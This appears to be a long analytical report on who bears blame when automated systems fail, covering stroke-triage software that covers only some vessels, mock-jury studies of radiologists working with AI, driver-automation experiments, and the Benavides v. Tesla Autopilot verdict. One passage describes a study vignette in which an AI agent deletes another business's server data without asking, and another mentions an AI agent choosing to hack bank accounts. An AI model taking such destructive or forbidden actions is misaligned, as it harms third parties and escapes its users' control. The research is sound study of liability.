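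The study probably overstates the software's performance a little, because an occlusion that the radiologist also missed would not have counted as a miss. It also measured only what the software detected, not which vessels the doctors thought the software covered.

They might have struggled to find out. The maker's figures for hospital B match those for ContaCT, which suggests that the product was Viz.ai's. The maker had not specified which vessels those figures covered, and ContaCT's 2018 indications for use referred only to a "large vessel occlusion". In October 2022, six months after the FDA's letter, Viz.ai obtained clearance for a revised version. Innolitics' *Viz LVO ContaCT* (2022) shows that the company filed to add information about the regions the software analyses. The new text named M1 and the end of the internal carotid artery.

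### Why no alert looks like a negative result

A hospital usually chooses the software, which the doctors on the stroke team then use on their phones. In the randomised trial *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, the care team had to download the app. Someone who joins the team later may never see the manual, let alone the FDA's summary. *Automated Vessel Occlusion Software in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2025), a review for stroke specialists, describes a "surprising lack of information" about how these products work and even who uses them.

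The timing makes the software seem more authoritative than it is. In the trial, transmission and analysis took less than five minutes on average, so the team knew whether there was an alert well before the radiologist reported. The ACR warns that this can leave the radiologist out of checking the result, and that doctors may mistake triage output for a diagnosis because it comes with "minimal to no warning". In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal says any over-reliance may come from a team trying to help the patient under severe time pressure. The other specialists know the brain's vessels well, but they may not study CT images as closely as a radiologist would. Tracing tiny branches from slice to slice is particularly hard on a smartphone in a bright room.

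Some products do carry a warning on the screen. Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage captions its preview images "not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only," according to Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2026). But users get a preview only when the software suspects an occlusion, so the caption reaches doctors who already have a reason to look at the scan. They don't see it when the software has found nothing, which is when a warning would be most useful.

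The absence of an alert can also mean several things. The software may have examined the right vessel and found it open, or missed a blockage there. It may not cover the blocked vessel, or it may have produced no result, as happened with 11 percent of the scans at hospital A. These cases look the same on a phone unless the app distinguishes them.

Keeping unsuitable scans away from the software is difficult. *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke* evaluated e-CTA, which its maker advises using only for strokes at the front of the brain. Doctors often cannot tell which part of the brain is affected until they have the scan, and nothing stops the software from analysing scans of strokes elsewhere in the brain.

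Coverage also varies between products. BriefCase-Triage's indications include the basilar artery, M2 and several smaller branches, none of which appear in Viz.ai's 2022 text. A doctor who moves between two hospitals could carry over expectations from the first hospital's software, much as the Asiana trainee did from the Airbus. That would be dangerous if the second hospital's software covers fewer arteries.

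### A worked example of partial scope

The figures in this example are invented. A hospital runs its software on 1,000 scans, of which 100 show an occlusion. Eighty of the occlusions are in vessels the software covers, and it catches 90 percent of those. It catches none of the other 20, and it wrongly flags 10 percent of the scans without an occlusion.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
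| Occlusion in a covered vessel | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Occlusion in another vessel | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| No occlusion | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 162 | 838 | 1,000 |

A doctor who has heard that the software is "90 percent sensitive", and thinks this applies to every vessel, expects it to miss 10 occlusions and leave 820 scans unflagged. The risk of an occlusion in an unflagged scan would then be 10 in 820, or 1.2 percent. The true risk is 28 in 838, or 3.3 percent, so the doctor would underestimate it by a factor of almost three when deciding whether to wake a radiologist.

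The doctor is right to find the lack of an alert somewhat reassuring, because the risk of a blockage has fallen from the 10 percent it was before the software ran. But the risk has fallen only for the vessels the software covers, from 8 percent to about 1 percent. For the other vessels it has risen slightly, from 2 percent (20 in 1,000) to 2.4 percent (20 in 838), because the flagged scans are no longer in the group. If a patient's symptoms suggest a blockage at the back of the brain, and the software does not cover that area, the doctor should not treat the lack of an alert as evidence against one.

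The invented software is better than the real products in the study, since it catches 72 percent of all the occlusions and they caught about 60 percent.

### Who would be at fault for a missed stroke

Suppose one of those 20 patients arrives at 3 a.m. with a blocked basilar artery. No alert comes, so the doctor on duty assumes the scan is clear and doesn't phone anyone. A radiologist finds the blockage at 6 a.m., too late to prevent serious brain damage.

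The case against the doctor starts with the software's intended use. Viz.ai's indications rule out relying on it "to make or confirm diagnosis", and the FDA has warned the profession that an unflagged scan may show an LVO. But ignoring the intended use is not negligent in itself, because clinicians may use products outside their labelled indications, as BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software* points out. A court would ask what a careful doctor would have done. The most specific instruction in the indications makes "notified clinicians" responsible for viewing the full images, which fits this doctor poorly because he or she received no notification. The patient's symptoms might matter more than any of these documents. If they clearly pointed to a stroke, a careful doctor would probably have phoned the radiologist whatever the software did.

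The hospital chose the product, decided whose phones would receive alerts and set the night staffing. Juries can award large damages over staffing. In a 2018 New York case, on-call residents at Westchester Medical Center overlooked signs of a stroke while no board-certified radiologist was on site, Radiology Business reported. An attending radiologist saw the basilar artery blockage about three hours later. The jury ordered the hospital network to pay $120 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York health system hit with record $120M malpractice verdict*. AI apparently played no part in the case, but a hospital that relied on the absence of an alert instead of having a radiologist on site at night could face a similar claim.

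A hospital can also measure the gap itself, since it already has the scans, software results and radiology reports, which were all that Kunst and colleagues needed. It is therefore better placed than an individual doctor to discover what its software misses, and harder to excuse if it doesn't check.

The patient would accuse the provider of failure to warn and defective design. The app could list the covered vessels permanently, or report "no occlusion suspected in the carotid or M1; other vessels not examined". Either change would probably cost little. The provider could reasonably reply that an explicit negative message might encourage doctors to use a triage tool to rule out strokes, but that objection doesn't apply to a permanent list. The provider would be in a weaker position if its indications named no vessels, although the doctor on duty may never see a limit stated in the official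 text.

All three defendants could also dispute causation. If the radiologist would have read the scan at six anyway, they could argue, as the FDA reasoned in 2018, that the software left the patient no worse off. The patient would have to show that someone acted differently because no alert came. Evidence that the doctor normally phoned the radiologist about suspected strokes would help, as would log records of 90 false alarms pushing other scans down the queue.

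### Current rules and guidance

The FDA turned its 2018 decision into a general rule in *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). Under the version in the eCFR, triage software runs in parallel with standard care, which "remains the default option for all cases". The labelling must describe the intended users, their training, and situations in which the device may fail, but the alert itself need not include those limits. The neighbouring rule for software that helps to detect and diagnose disease requires a description of any training materials that ensure users are "fully aware of how to interpret and apply the device output". The triage rule has no such requirement, perhaps because an alert seems to need no interpretation.

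In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It encourages makers to explain a product's function and limitations in clear, user-friendly labelling, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Such labelling would address the problem directly, but the guidance only recommends it, and the final version is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda.

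The agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) changes little for stroke tools. It explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, and software that analyses medical images is not exempt. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute confirmed to Carey that this applies to triage products.

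Harrison.ai had asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software, including triage tools, from review before sale, arguing that radiologists readily detect changes in such software that affect safety. In a decision of 1 April 2026, the FDA disagreed because people may not know that an output was wrong until it has led to a misdiagnosis, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. This is a more cautious view of human checking than the FDA took in 2018, when it relied on radiologists to catch the software's misses, although the decision concerns errors in the output rather than gaps in coverage.

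No court appears to have decided who is responsible when triage software does not flag a stroke. The closest evidence on how jurors would judge the radiologist comes from experiments with hypothetical cases.

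## Experiments on how people divide blame between a person and an AI system

Suppose the radiologist who reads the stroke patient's scan at 6 a.m. also misses the blockage, and the patient sues. The radiologist's lawyer might point out that the software hadn't detected the blockage either. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this defence on 1,334 US adults acting as mock jurors in a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI.

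### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

Each participant read a vignette, a short invented case, about a radiologist facing a lawsuit. For 652 participants the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and for the other 682 a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the case. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who did so:

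| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors learn that 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; jurors learn that 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the share of participants who sided with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher when an AI had found the bleed than when no AI was used (p = 0.01), even though the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". Someone who believes this would assume that a radiologist who disagrees with the AI is wrong.

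Jurors could also have better reasons, since the AI's success suggests that the bleed was visible and its flag warned the radiologist. The experiment doesn't separate these two reasons, but a court might have to. For example, if a patient's lawyer ran the old scan through new software after the injury, a positive result would suggest that the bleed was visible, but the radiologist would have had no warning.

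When the AI also missed the bleed, the share of people siding with the patient was about 6 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). With about 130 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from an 18-point drop to a 6-point rise, so AuntMinnie's conclusion that the AI's miss neither helped nor harmed the defence is a little too strong. In the lung cancer case the difference was under 2 points, so any benefit to the radiologist is probably small.

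The radiologist in the stroke case might get even less help. The AI in the vignettes had checked for the abnormality and missed it, which is some evidence that it was hard to see. Stroke software that does not cover the basilar artery provides no such evidence when it does not flag a blockage there. A lawyer who told the jury that "even the AI missed it" would wrongly imply that the software had checked that artery.

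### What the error rates mean to jurors

In the study, the false discovery rate is the share of an AI's flags that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged scans that contain the abnormality. In the worked example of the stroke software, 90 of the 162 flagged scans showed no occlusion, so the false discovery rate was 56 percent. The false omission rate was 3.3 percent.

Even good software can have a high false discovery rate when the disease is rare, for the same reason that most alarms about rare dosing errors are false. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* plots the false discovery and false omission rates for invasive cancers in screening mammograms. The false discovery scale runs from 60 to 100 percent, and the false omission scale stops at 0.7 percent.

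The evidence that disclosing the rates helps the radiologist considerably comes mainly from the brain bleed case. When the AI had found the bleed, disclosure lowered the share siding with the patient by 24 points, to a level not significantly different from the version without AI. When the AI had also missed it, the share fell by 16 points. In the lung cancer case the falls were only about 6 and 7 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The researchers suggest that jurors may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity.

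The researchers think that reminding jurors that the AI is imperfect makes them more forgiving of human errors of perception. That may be what happened, but it isn't clear that the jurors were right to become more lenient. If half of the AI's flags are false, a flagged patient still has a 50% chance of having a brain bleed. A careful radiologist would treat that as a strong reason to look again.

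The choice of statistic could matter too. The stroke software's false omission rate is only 3.3 percent, meaning that 3.3 percent of the scans it clears contain an occlusion, but it misses 28 percent of all occlusions. A radiologist who missed the same blockage as the software might prefer to cite the lower figure, because a miss by such accurate software suggests a difficult scan. If the researchers' explanation is right, however, the higher figure might also help the radiologist, because it makes errors seem normal. The experiment tested only the low rate, so it can't show which would persuade jurors more.

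### One reading or two

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's working method matters, in a study that Nature Health published on 10 March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

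In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already in view. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with its result. Of the 142 participants given the single-reading version, 106 (74.7 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9 percent) given the two-reading version. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002).

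These figures are close to the earlier ones for an AI that found the bleed (72.9 percent) and for no AI (56.3 percent). An independent first reading may therefore remove most of the penalty for contradicting a correct AI, although the two sets of figures come from separate experiments. According to the preprint, the benefit might come from reading the scan twice or from giving an opinion before seeing the AI's. A hospital would want to know which, because if only giving an opinion first helps, reading the scan twice with the AI's result in view would not protect the radiologist.

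In both versions of the vignette, the radiologist dismissed a correct flag and the patient suffered the same injury. Jurors can still reasonably distinguish the two, because negligence depends on the care taken, and a second reading is extra care. A second reading might also prevent errors, since asking people for their own judgment first has reduced over-reliance in other experiments, but this study measured only what jurors thought. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to decide for itself how to balance reading time against legal risk.

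### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

An AI's recommendation also affects how people judge a doctor's choice of treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) told participants about a chemotherapy dose that had harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

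The sample included 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a doctor was careless. The average ratings, arranged by the dose the patient received, were:

| Dose given and AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
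| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

US adults rated either dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it. They rated the standard dose 0.29 points higher than the non-standard one, so agreeing with the AI raised ratings slightly more than following usual medical practice did. German physicians were more lenient overall. They rated the non-standard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it, which brought its rating up to that of the standard dose.

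The US results repeat those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). The effects are modest, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale. But the effects are all in the same direction, even though following the AI's advice always harmed the patient.

### Fear of blame and deference to the AI

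Baird worries that radiologists will learn from these attitudes not to disagree with AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he says wrongly disagreeing with the AI "will be used against you", while patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up tests.

Suppose an AI flags possible bleeding on 100 brain scans that a radiologist believes are clear, and the radiologist is right about 97. If the radiologist overrules every flag, three patients have bleeds that were missed, and each can point to a warning the radiologist dismissed. If the radiologist always defers, 97 patients get a wrong result. Some of them may go without a clot-dissolving drug they needed, but few will learn that the radiologist had thought the scan was clear. Deferring might therefore be safer for the radiologist even when it is worse for patients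 as a group.

*Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings in their image archives, where a patient's lawyer could later look for them. It also cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52 percent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

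It is much less certain that fear of blame changes doctors' decisions, because these experiments measured the opinions of potential jurors and medical experts. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors choose treatments by calculating their legal risk, and expect liability to affect their decisions indirectly, through hospital policies and insurers. This seems plausible, since a hospital could require a written reason for every flag a doctor overrules, and a busy doctor might then accept doubtful flags to avoid the paperwork.

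Some pressure to take AI seriously could also help patients, since doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues missed most of the benefit a language model could have provided. The pressure becomes harmful when a doctor has evidence the AI lacks, or when the question is outside the AI's scope. Jurors would need to hear about that evidence to tell a justified disagreement from a careless one.

### Drivers and automated cars

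*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports five studies. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. One was the main driver, and the other monitored and could intervene.

In some cases, the main driver was on a safe course and the monitor wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put far more blame on the one who had erred, whether human or machine. In other cases, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in, so both had erred. In the first study, with 786 participants, people rated the human in these cases about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale of blame and causal responsibility.

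People seem to blame a machine less for the same error when a human is also present. A machine acting as main driver received a blame score of 57 when a person was monitoring it and 68 when another machine was. In the second study, a fully automated car scored 76.

Awad and Levine concluded that juries might excuse carmakers too readily, and that federal safety rules might be needed to correct this. Their later results make that conclusion less convincing. When 375 participants read the cases as realistic newspaper articles, the gap in blame between human and machine was about 11 points. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read similar articles, it was only 2.6 points. The direction was consistent, but expert testimony at a trial might eliminate a gap that small.

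Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether people excuse a driver who had little chance of preventing the crash. In their vignettes, a car drives itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly prompts the driver to take over, and the driver fails to do so. The 250 participants read that the driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or letting their mind wander.

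Participants understood that distraction made drivers less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. Yet they blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to look for a podcast. They also did not shift blame to the car or its maker when they thought the driver was less able to respond. This pattern is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, and it is hard to reconcile with the laboratory evidence that people monitor reliable automation poorly. A provider that gives drivers a long, monotonous monitoring task can foresee that their minds will wander, but participants seem to have given this little weight.

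In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, the last of which always ended in a crash. An AI let each participant choose from six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Participants with only one option felt less responsible for the crash, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one option could still reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. The number of options did not significantly change how responsible participants considered the developer.

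### Teammates and advisers

Office workers, too, may be held more responsible for a mistake when they work with an AI than with a human colleague. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. In each, participants learned that a two-member bank team had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, but not which member was at fault. They gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was another person.

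This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human, although people usually prefer to shift blame to others. The data suggest that people see an AI as having less autonomy, meaning less freedom to act differently, and so see the human as the one who could have intervened. An operator may therefore be less protected from blame when sharing a task with an AI than when sharing it with a colleague.

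People seem to assign AI advisers only slightly less responsibility than human advisers. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale where 50 meant an equal split and higher scores meant more responsibility for the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed advice to act unselfishly, a human adviser scored 37.5 and an AI adviser 35.0. Participants did not punish decision-makers more or less for following an AI instead of a person.

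Blame can also depend on who carries out the act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes a case in which an AI tells a person to make money, and the person independently decides to hack bank accounts. In cases like this, participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. An AI agent that chooses a harmful method on its own might therefore be blamed more than an AI that only gives advice.

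### When the law removes the AI from the verdict

A court cannot make an AI system pay damages, so jurors who assign it a share of the fault have to reassign that share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how they do so. Each of 199 mock jurors judged two of four cases, dividing fault among the victim, the AI's provider, its user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. About 36 percent of participants had initially blamed the AI in at least one case.

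Three participants happened to start from the same division, with 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the provider, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. Their second answers show how differently jurors can treat the AI's share:

| | Victim | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share rises in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The provider's share falls | 25% | 30% | 45% |

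If the damages were $100,000, the victim would lose $10,000 under the first division and $25,000 under the third. Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, 71 moved some or all of its share to the victim or the user. In about a quarter of them, the increase was more than proportional.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", a term based on the assumption, made for comparison, that the provider should absorb the whole share of blame. The assumption is reasonable, since an employer usually answers for an employee's mistakes. But a juror who blames the AI, then decides on reflection that the user gave it a careless instruction, is not necessarily wrong.

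One of the cases resembles recent disputes over coding agents. A restaurant owner gives an AI the password to a server he shares with a neighbour's electronics store and asks it to fix his slow website. The server is full, so the AI deletes old data without asking, and most of it belongs to the store. The store owner set up the server and ignored two emails recommending backups. With the AI removed from the verdict, jurors gave the store owner, the victim, an average of 41 percent of the fault.

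### What the operator had been told

None of these experiments varied what the operator had been told about the system's scope. This is a serious gap for disputes over mismatched expectations, because the provider's statements are often the main evidence of what the operator should have known.

In one case from the study by Nguyen and colleagues, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot whose provider trains the system on user uploads by default. Other users then extract long passages from the novel. One participant first gave the provider 10 percent of the fault, then raised this to 51 percent on the assumption that the provider had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, although the case did not say so. The participant had also just learned that 51 percent would make the provider liable for all the damages owed. They may therefore have made the assumption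 to justify a result they wanted, but even then they chose a broken promise as the justification.

In another case, an AI's diet plan warned people with kidney disease to see a doctor first. The victim had kidney disease but ignored the warning and added a fast a friend had suggested. Jurors gave him 64 percent of the fault on average. The warning probably raised his share, but the experiment had no version without it for comparison.

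Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving mock jurors the missed stroke case from the previous section and varying one sentence. Some jurors would read that the doctor had been told the software "detects large vessel occlusions", and others that the doctor had received a list of the vessels it covers. If jurors who read about the list assigned the doctor more of the fault, providers would have a legal reason to state their software's limits clearly.

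### From vignettes to verdicts

Because they use random assignment, these experiments are good at showing how changing one fact affects people's judgments, but they are much less reliable for predicting verdicts. Most participants read a page or less and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear each side's expert witnesses disagree about what a careful radiologist would have seen. If an expert convinced jurors that the bleed was obvious, the AI's output might hardly affect their verdict.

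Jurors also receive instructions from a judge, who can explain that reasonable care does not mean perfection. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to this than most researchers by having participants learn three legal tests and pass questions on them before starting. The tests were whether someone lacked care, whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether it was foreseeable.

Participants judge every vignette with hindsight, since they know from the start that the bleed was there or that the pedestrian died. This may explain why more than half of the mock jurors found against the radiologist even when no AI was involved. Because every group had the same hindsight, it should distort the differences between groups less than the percentages themselves. It could still exaggerate the AI's effect if people who know about the bleed find it hard to imagine doubting a correct flag.

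Jury deliberation could shrink or enlarge these effects. Suppose a court draws 12 jurors at random from people like those in the brain bleed experiment. Without AI, 56.3 percent of individuals side with the patient, so the chance that at least seven of the 12 start on the patient's side is about 56 percent. When the AI found the bleed, 72.9 percent of individuals side with the patient, and that chance is about 92 percent. If juries usually adopt the view of their initial majority, a moderate change in individual opinions could decide many cases. But jurors who argue about the evidence may also correct one another's belief that AI is never wrong.

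Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, according to Penn State. Mock-jury results may therefore matter mainly in negotiations, where a hospital's lawyers have to guess what a jury would do. Settlements also leave researchers with few real verdicts to compare with the experiments. *Benavides v. Tesla* is one of the few verdicts in which a jury assigned percentages of fault to a person and the provider of an automated system.

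## The Tesla Autopilot verdict in Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping it would help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. He later testified that he chose it for its advanced autonomous driving package, although the version he paid for lacked the hardware that Tesla's future self-driving software would need. On 25 April 2019, a few miles from his home, the car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent.

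### The crash

Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot combined cruise control, which managed speed and the distance to the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The car also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Engineers class Autopilot as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, meaning it can steer and control speed but the driver must supervise it constantly.

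McGee was driving along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, with Autopilot on. The cruise control held the car to 45 mph on roads like this. McGee pressed the accelerator, by no more than 20 percent, and raised the speed to 62 mph. This overrode the cruise control, so it would no longer brake, but Autosteer kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. The trainee on Flight 214 had also disabled one function of the automation by moving a lever by hand, and a display had shown the change.

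Insurance Journal reported that McGee was on hold with American Airlines to change a flight when he dropped his phone and began looking for it. The road ahead ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds of travel at 62 mph.

The car's software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm about them and did not brake. Autopilot displayed a visual alert and shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision. The car then hit the side of the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He told police that he had dropped his phone and had been using cruise control.

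The court papers differ on how many warnings he received. According to the order, the only warning between the braking alert and the crash came when Autopilot shut off. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds before the crash. Both accounts can be true only if most of those five came in the roughly nine seconds before the braking alert.

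### What McGee expected

McGee testified that he knew before the crash that it was his job to notice a stop sign or a flashing red light. But he believed that Autopilot would help him avoid collisions, and that if there was a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it".

| | McGee's expectation | Tesla's warnings, as the company describes them | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | He had to stop the car himself | The car does not stop for stop signs | Detected the sign and did not brake |
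| Parked vehicle | The car would stop | Emergency braking covers only hazards in the car's lane | Detected the Tahoe and did not brake |
| Steering | The car would stay in its lane | Autosteer is for highways and limited-access roads, with an attentive driver | Steered until shortly before the crash |

McGee correctly understood how the car would handle the stop sign, but not how it would handle the parked car. Experience may explain the difference. He had driven to that stop sign dozens of times, and he agreed that the car had stopped only because he braked. He learned nothing from those trips about what the car would do if he failed to stop and someone had parked beyond the junction.

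At trial, he accepted full responsibility for driving the car but said he had counted on Autopilot to help if he made a mistake. He told the jurors he felt that "it failed me", according to Insurance Journal. Tesla's engineers, however, were relying on the driver to watch the road.

This testimony calls for some caution. McGee had less money at stake because he had already settled with the victims' side, but a driver who has killed someone has reason to remember relying on the car. His remark to police about cruise control is better evidence that he was relying on the car, because he made the remark within minutes or hours of the crash. It doesn't show that he expected the car to brake for obstacles.

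McGee's record with Autopilot also complicates both sides' arguments. In about three months, he received 23 "strikeouts", which are lockouts from Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On his last drive, he already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another. He could hardly claim that he hadn't been warned to pay attention. But he may also have learned from the lockouts that the penalty for looking away was a short stop at the roadside.

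### Three alleged defects

The jury considered claims of defective design and failure to warn. Florida courts apply both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-utility test to designs. A Florida statute also requires juries to consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture. The plaintiffs named three defects.

They argued first that Tesla should have used geofencing, which blocks a feature outside approved locations. According to the manual, Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. Tesla replied that of the more than 70 models with driver assistance on sale in 2019, only the hands-free Cadillac CT6 had geofencing. It also said that geofencing would have helped little because Autopilot followed lane markings instead of a map.

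This last point is hard to reconcile with the 45 mph limit, which the car applied because it was not on a highway. If the software could lower the speed for that reason, it could presumably have kept automatic steering off too. It is less clear whether that would have saved Benavides Leon, since McGee could have sped and dropped his phone in any car.

The second alleged defect was the driver monitoring, which checked whether McGee's hands were on the wheel. Tesla said the system had detected his hands continuously for the last 20 seconds, and cited this as proof that he was in control. But a driver can hold the wheel while looking at the floor, which the monitoring missed. Tesla also said only four cars at the time used cameras to watch the driver, and that no extra monitoring would have changed the behaviour of someone so reckless.

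The monitoring claim seems the plaintiffs' strongest, because Tesla had recorded this driver's strikeouts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, it did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. If a company can tell that a driver keeps ignoring warnings, it has less reason to assume that the next warning will work.

The third claim was that the car should have warned McGee or braked. The collision warning and emergency braking could both operate at up to 90 mph, and the car had detected the Tahoe. Tesla replied that it had designed these features to respond only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. The car had detected the Tahoe in a "shadow mode", which collected data to develop future features and could not control the car. Tesla also said that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would often brake unnecessarily,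 and that tests showed none of the top-rated 2019 cars could have avoided this crash.

Tesla's answer is fairly convincing on the technology. The plaintiffs' own expert, Alan Moore, never concluded that the emergency braking should have triggered. But the claim it answers is also the one closest to what McGee expected. Tesla argued that no ordinary consumer would expect a car to do what no existing car could do, but most buyers don't know where that limit is. A driver who sees a car steer itself and keep its distance from other traffic could reasonably guess that it would also brake for a large parked vehicle.

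### Whether Tesla had to warn him

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn of an obvious danger, since everyone knows that speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone can kill someone. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the same argument on appeal.

The argument depends on how one describes the danger. Distracted driving is obviously dangerous, but it isn't obvious that a car might detect a parked vehicle and do nothing. If the second danger is the relevant one, the adequacy of the warnings matters. The dashboard alert about the cruise control was specific and came more than a minute before the crash. But emergency braking was a separate feature, so a driver who read the alert could still have expected the car to brake in an emergency.

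Tesla also disputed causation. McGee admitted that he had never read the manual, and Florida courts have held that an inadequate warning cannot have caused an injury to someone who did not read it. The plaintiffs objected that the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen and hard to access. Applied strictly, Tesla's rule would favour a maker whose warnings are so hard to find that nobody reads them. But a paper manual might not have helped McGee, who testified that he hadn't read the manuals for his other cars.

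*Benavides v. Tesla*, a report critical of the court, says Bloom reasoned that McGee might have had trouble reading the warnings and that the warnings were more like instructions. This matters because an instruction to stay attentive may not explain what the car will fail to do. Still, the manual's passage on Autosteer said that ignoring it could cause "injury or death".

### The name Autopilot and Tesla's marketing

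Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had released a video with the words "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." In September 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the car would use radar to detect anything large, metallic or dense and would start to brake, which is very close to what McGee believed about parked cars. Musk said "It actually doesn't matter what the object is," and that braking probably worked better with Autopilot on.

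There is no evidence that McGee saw the video or heard Musk's claims. He said his beliefs came from information on the car and probably from videos online or on Tesla's website, one of which showed people driving without using their hands. He did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car.

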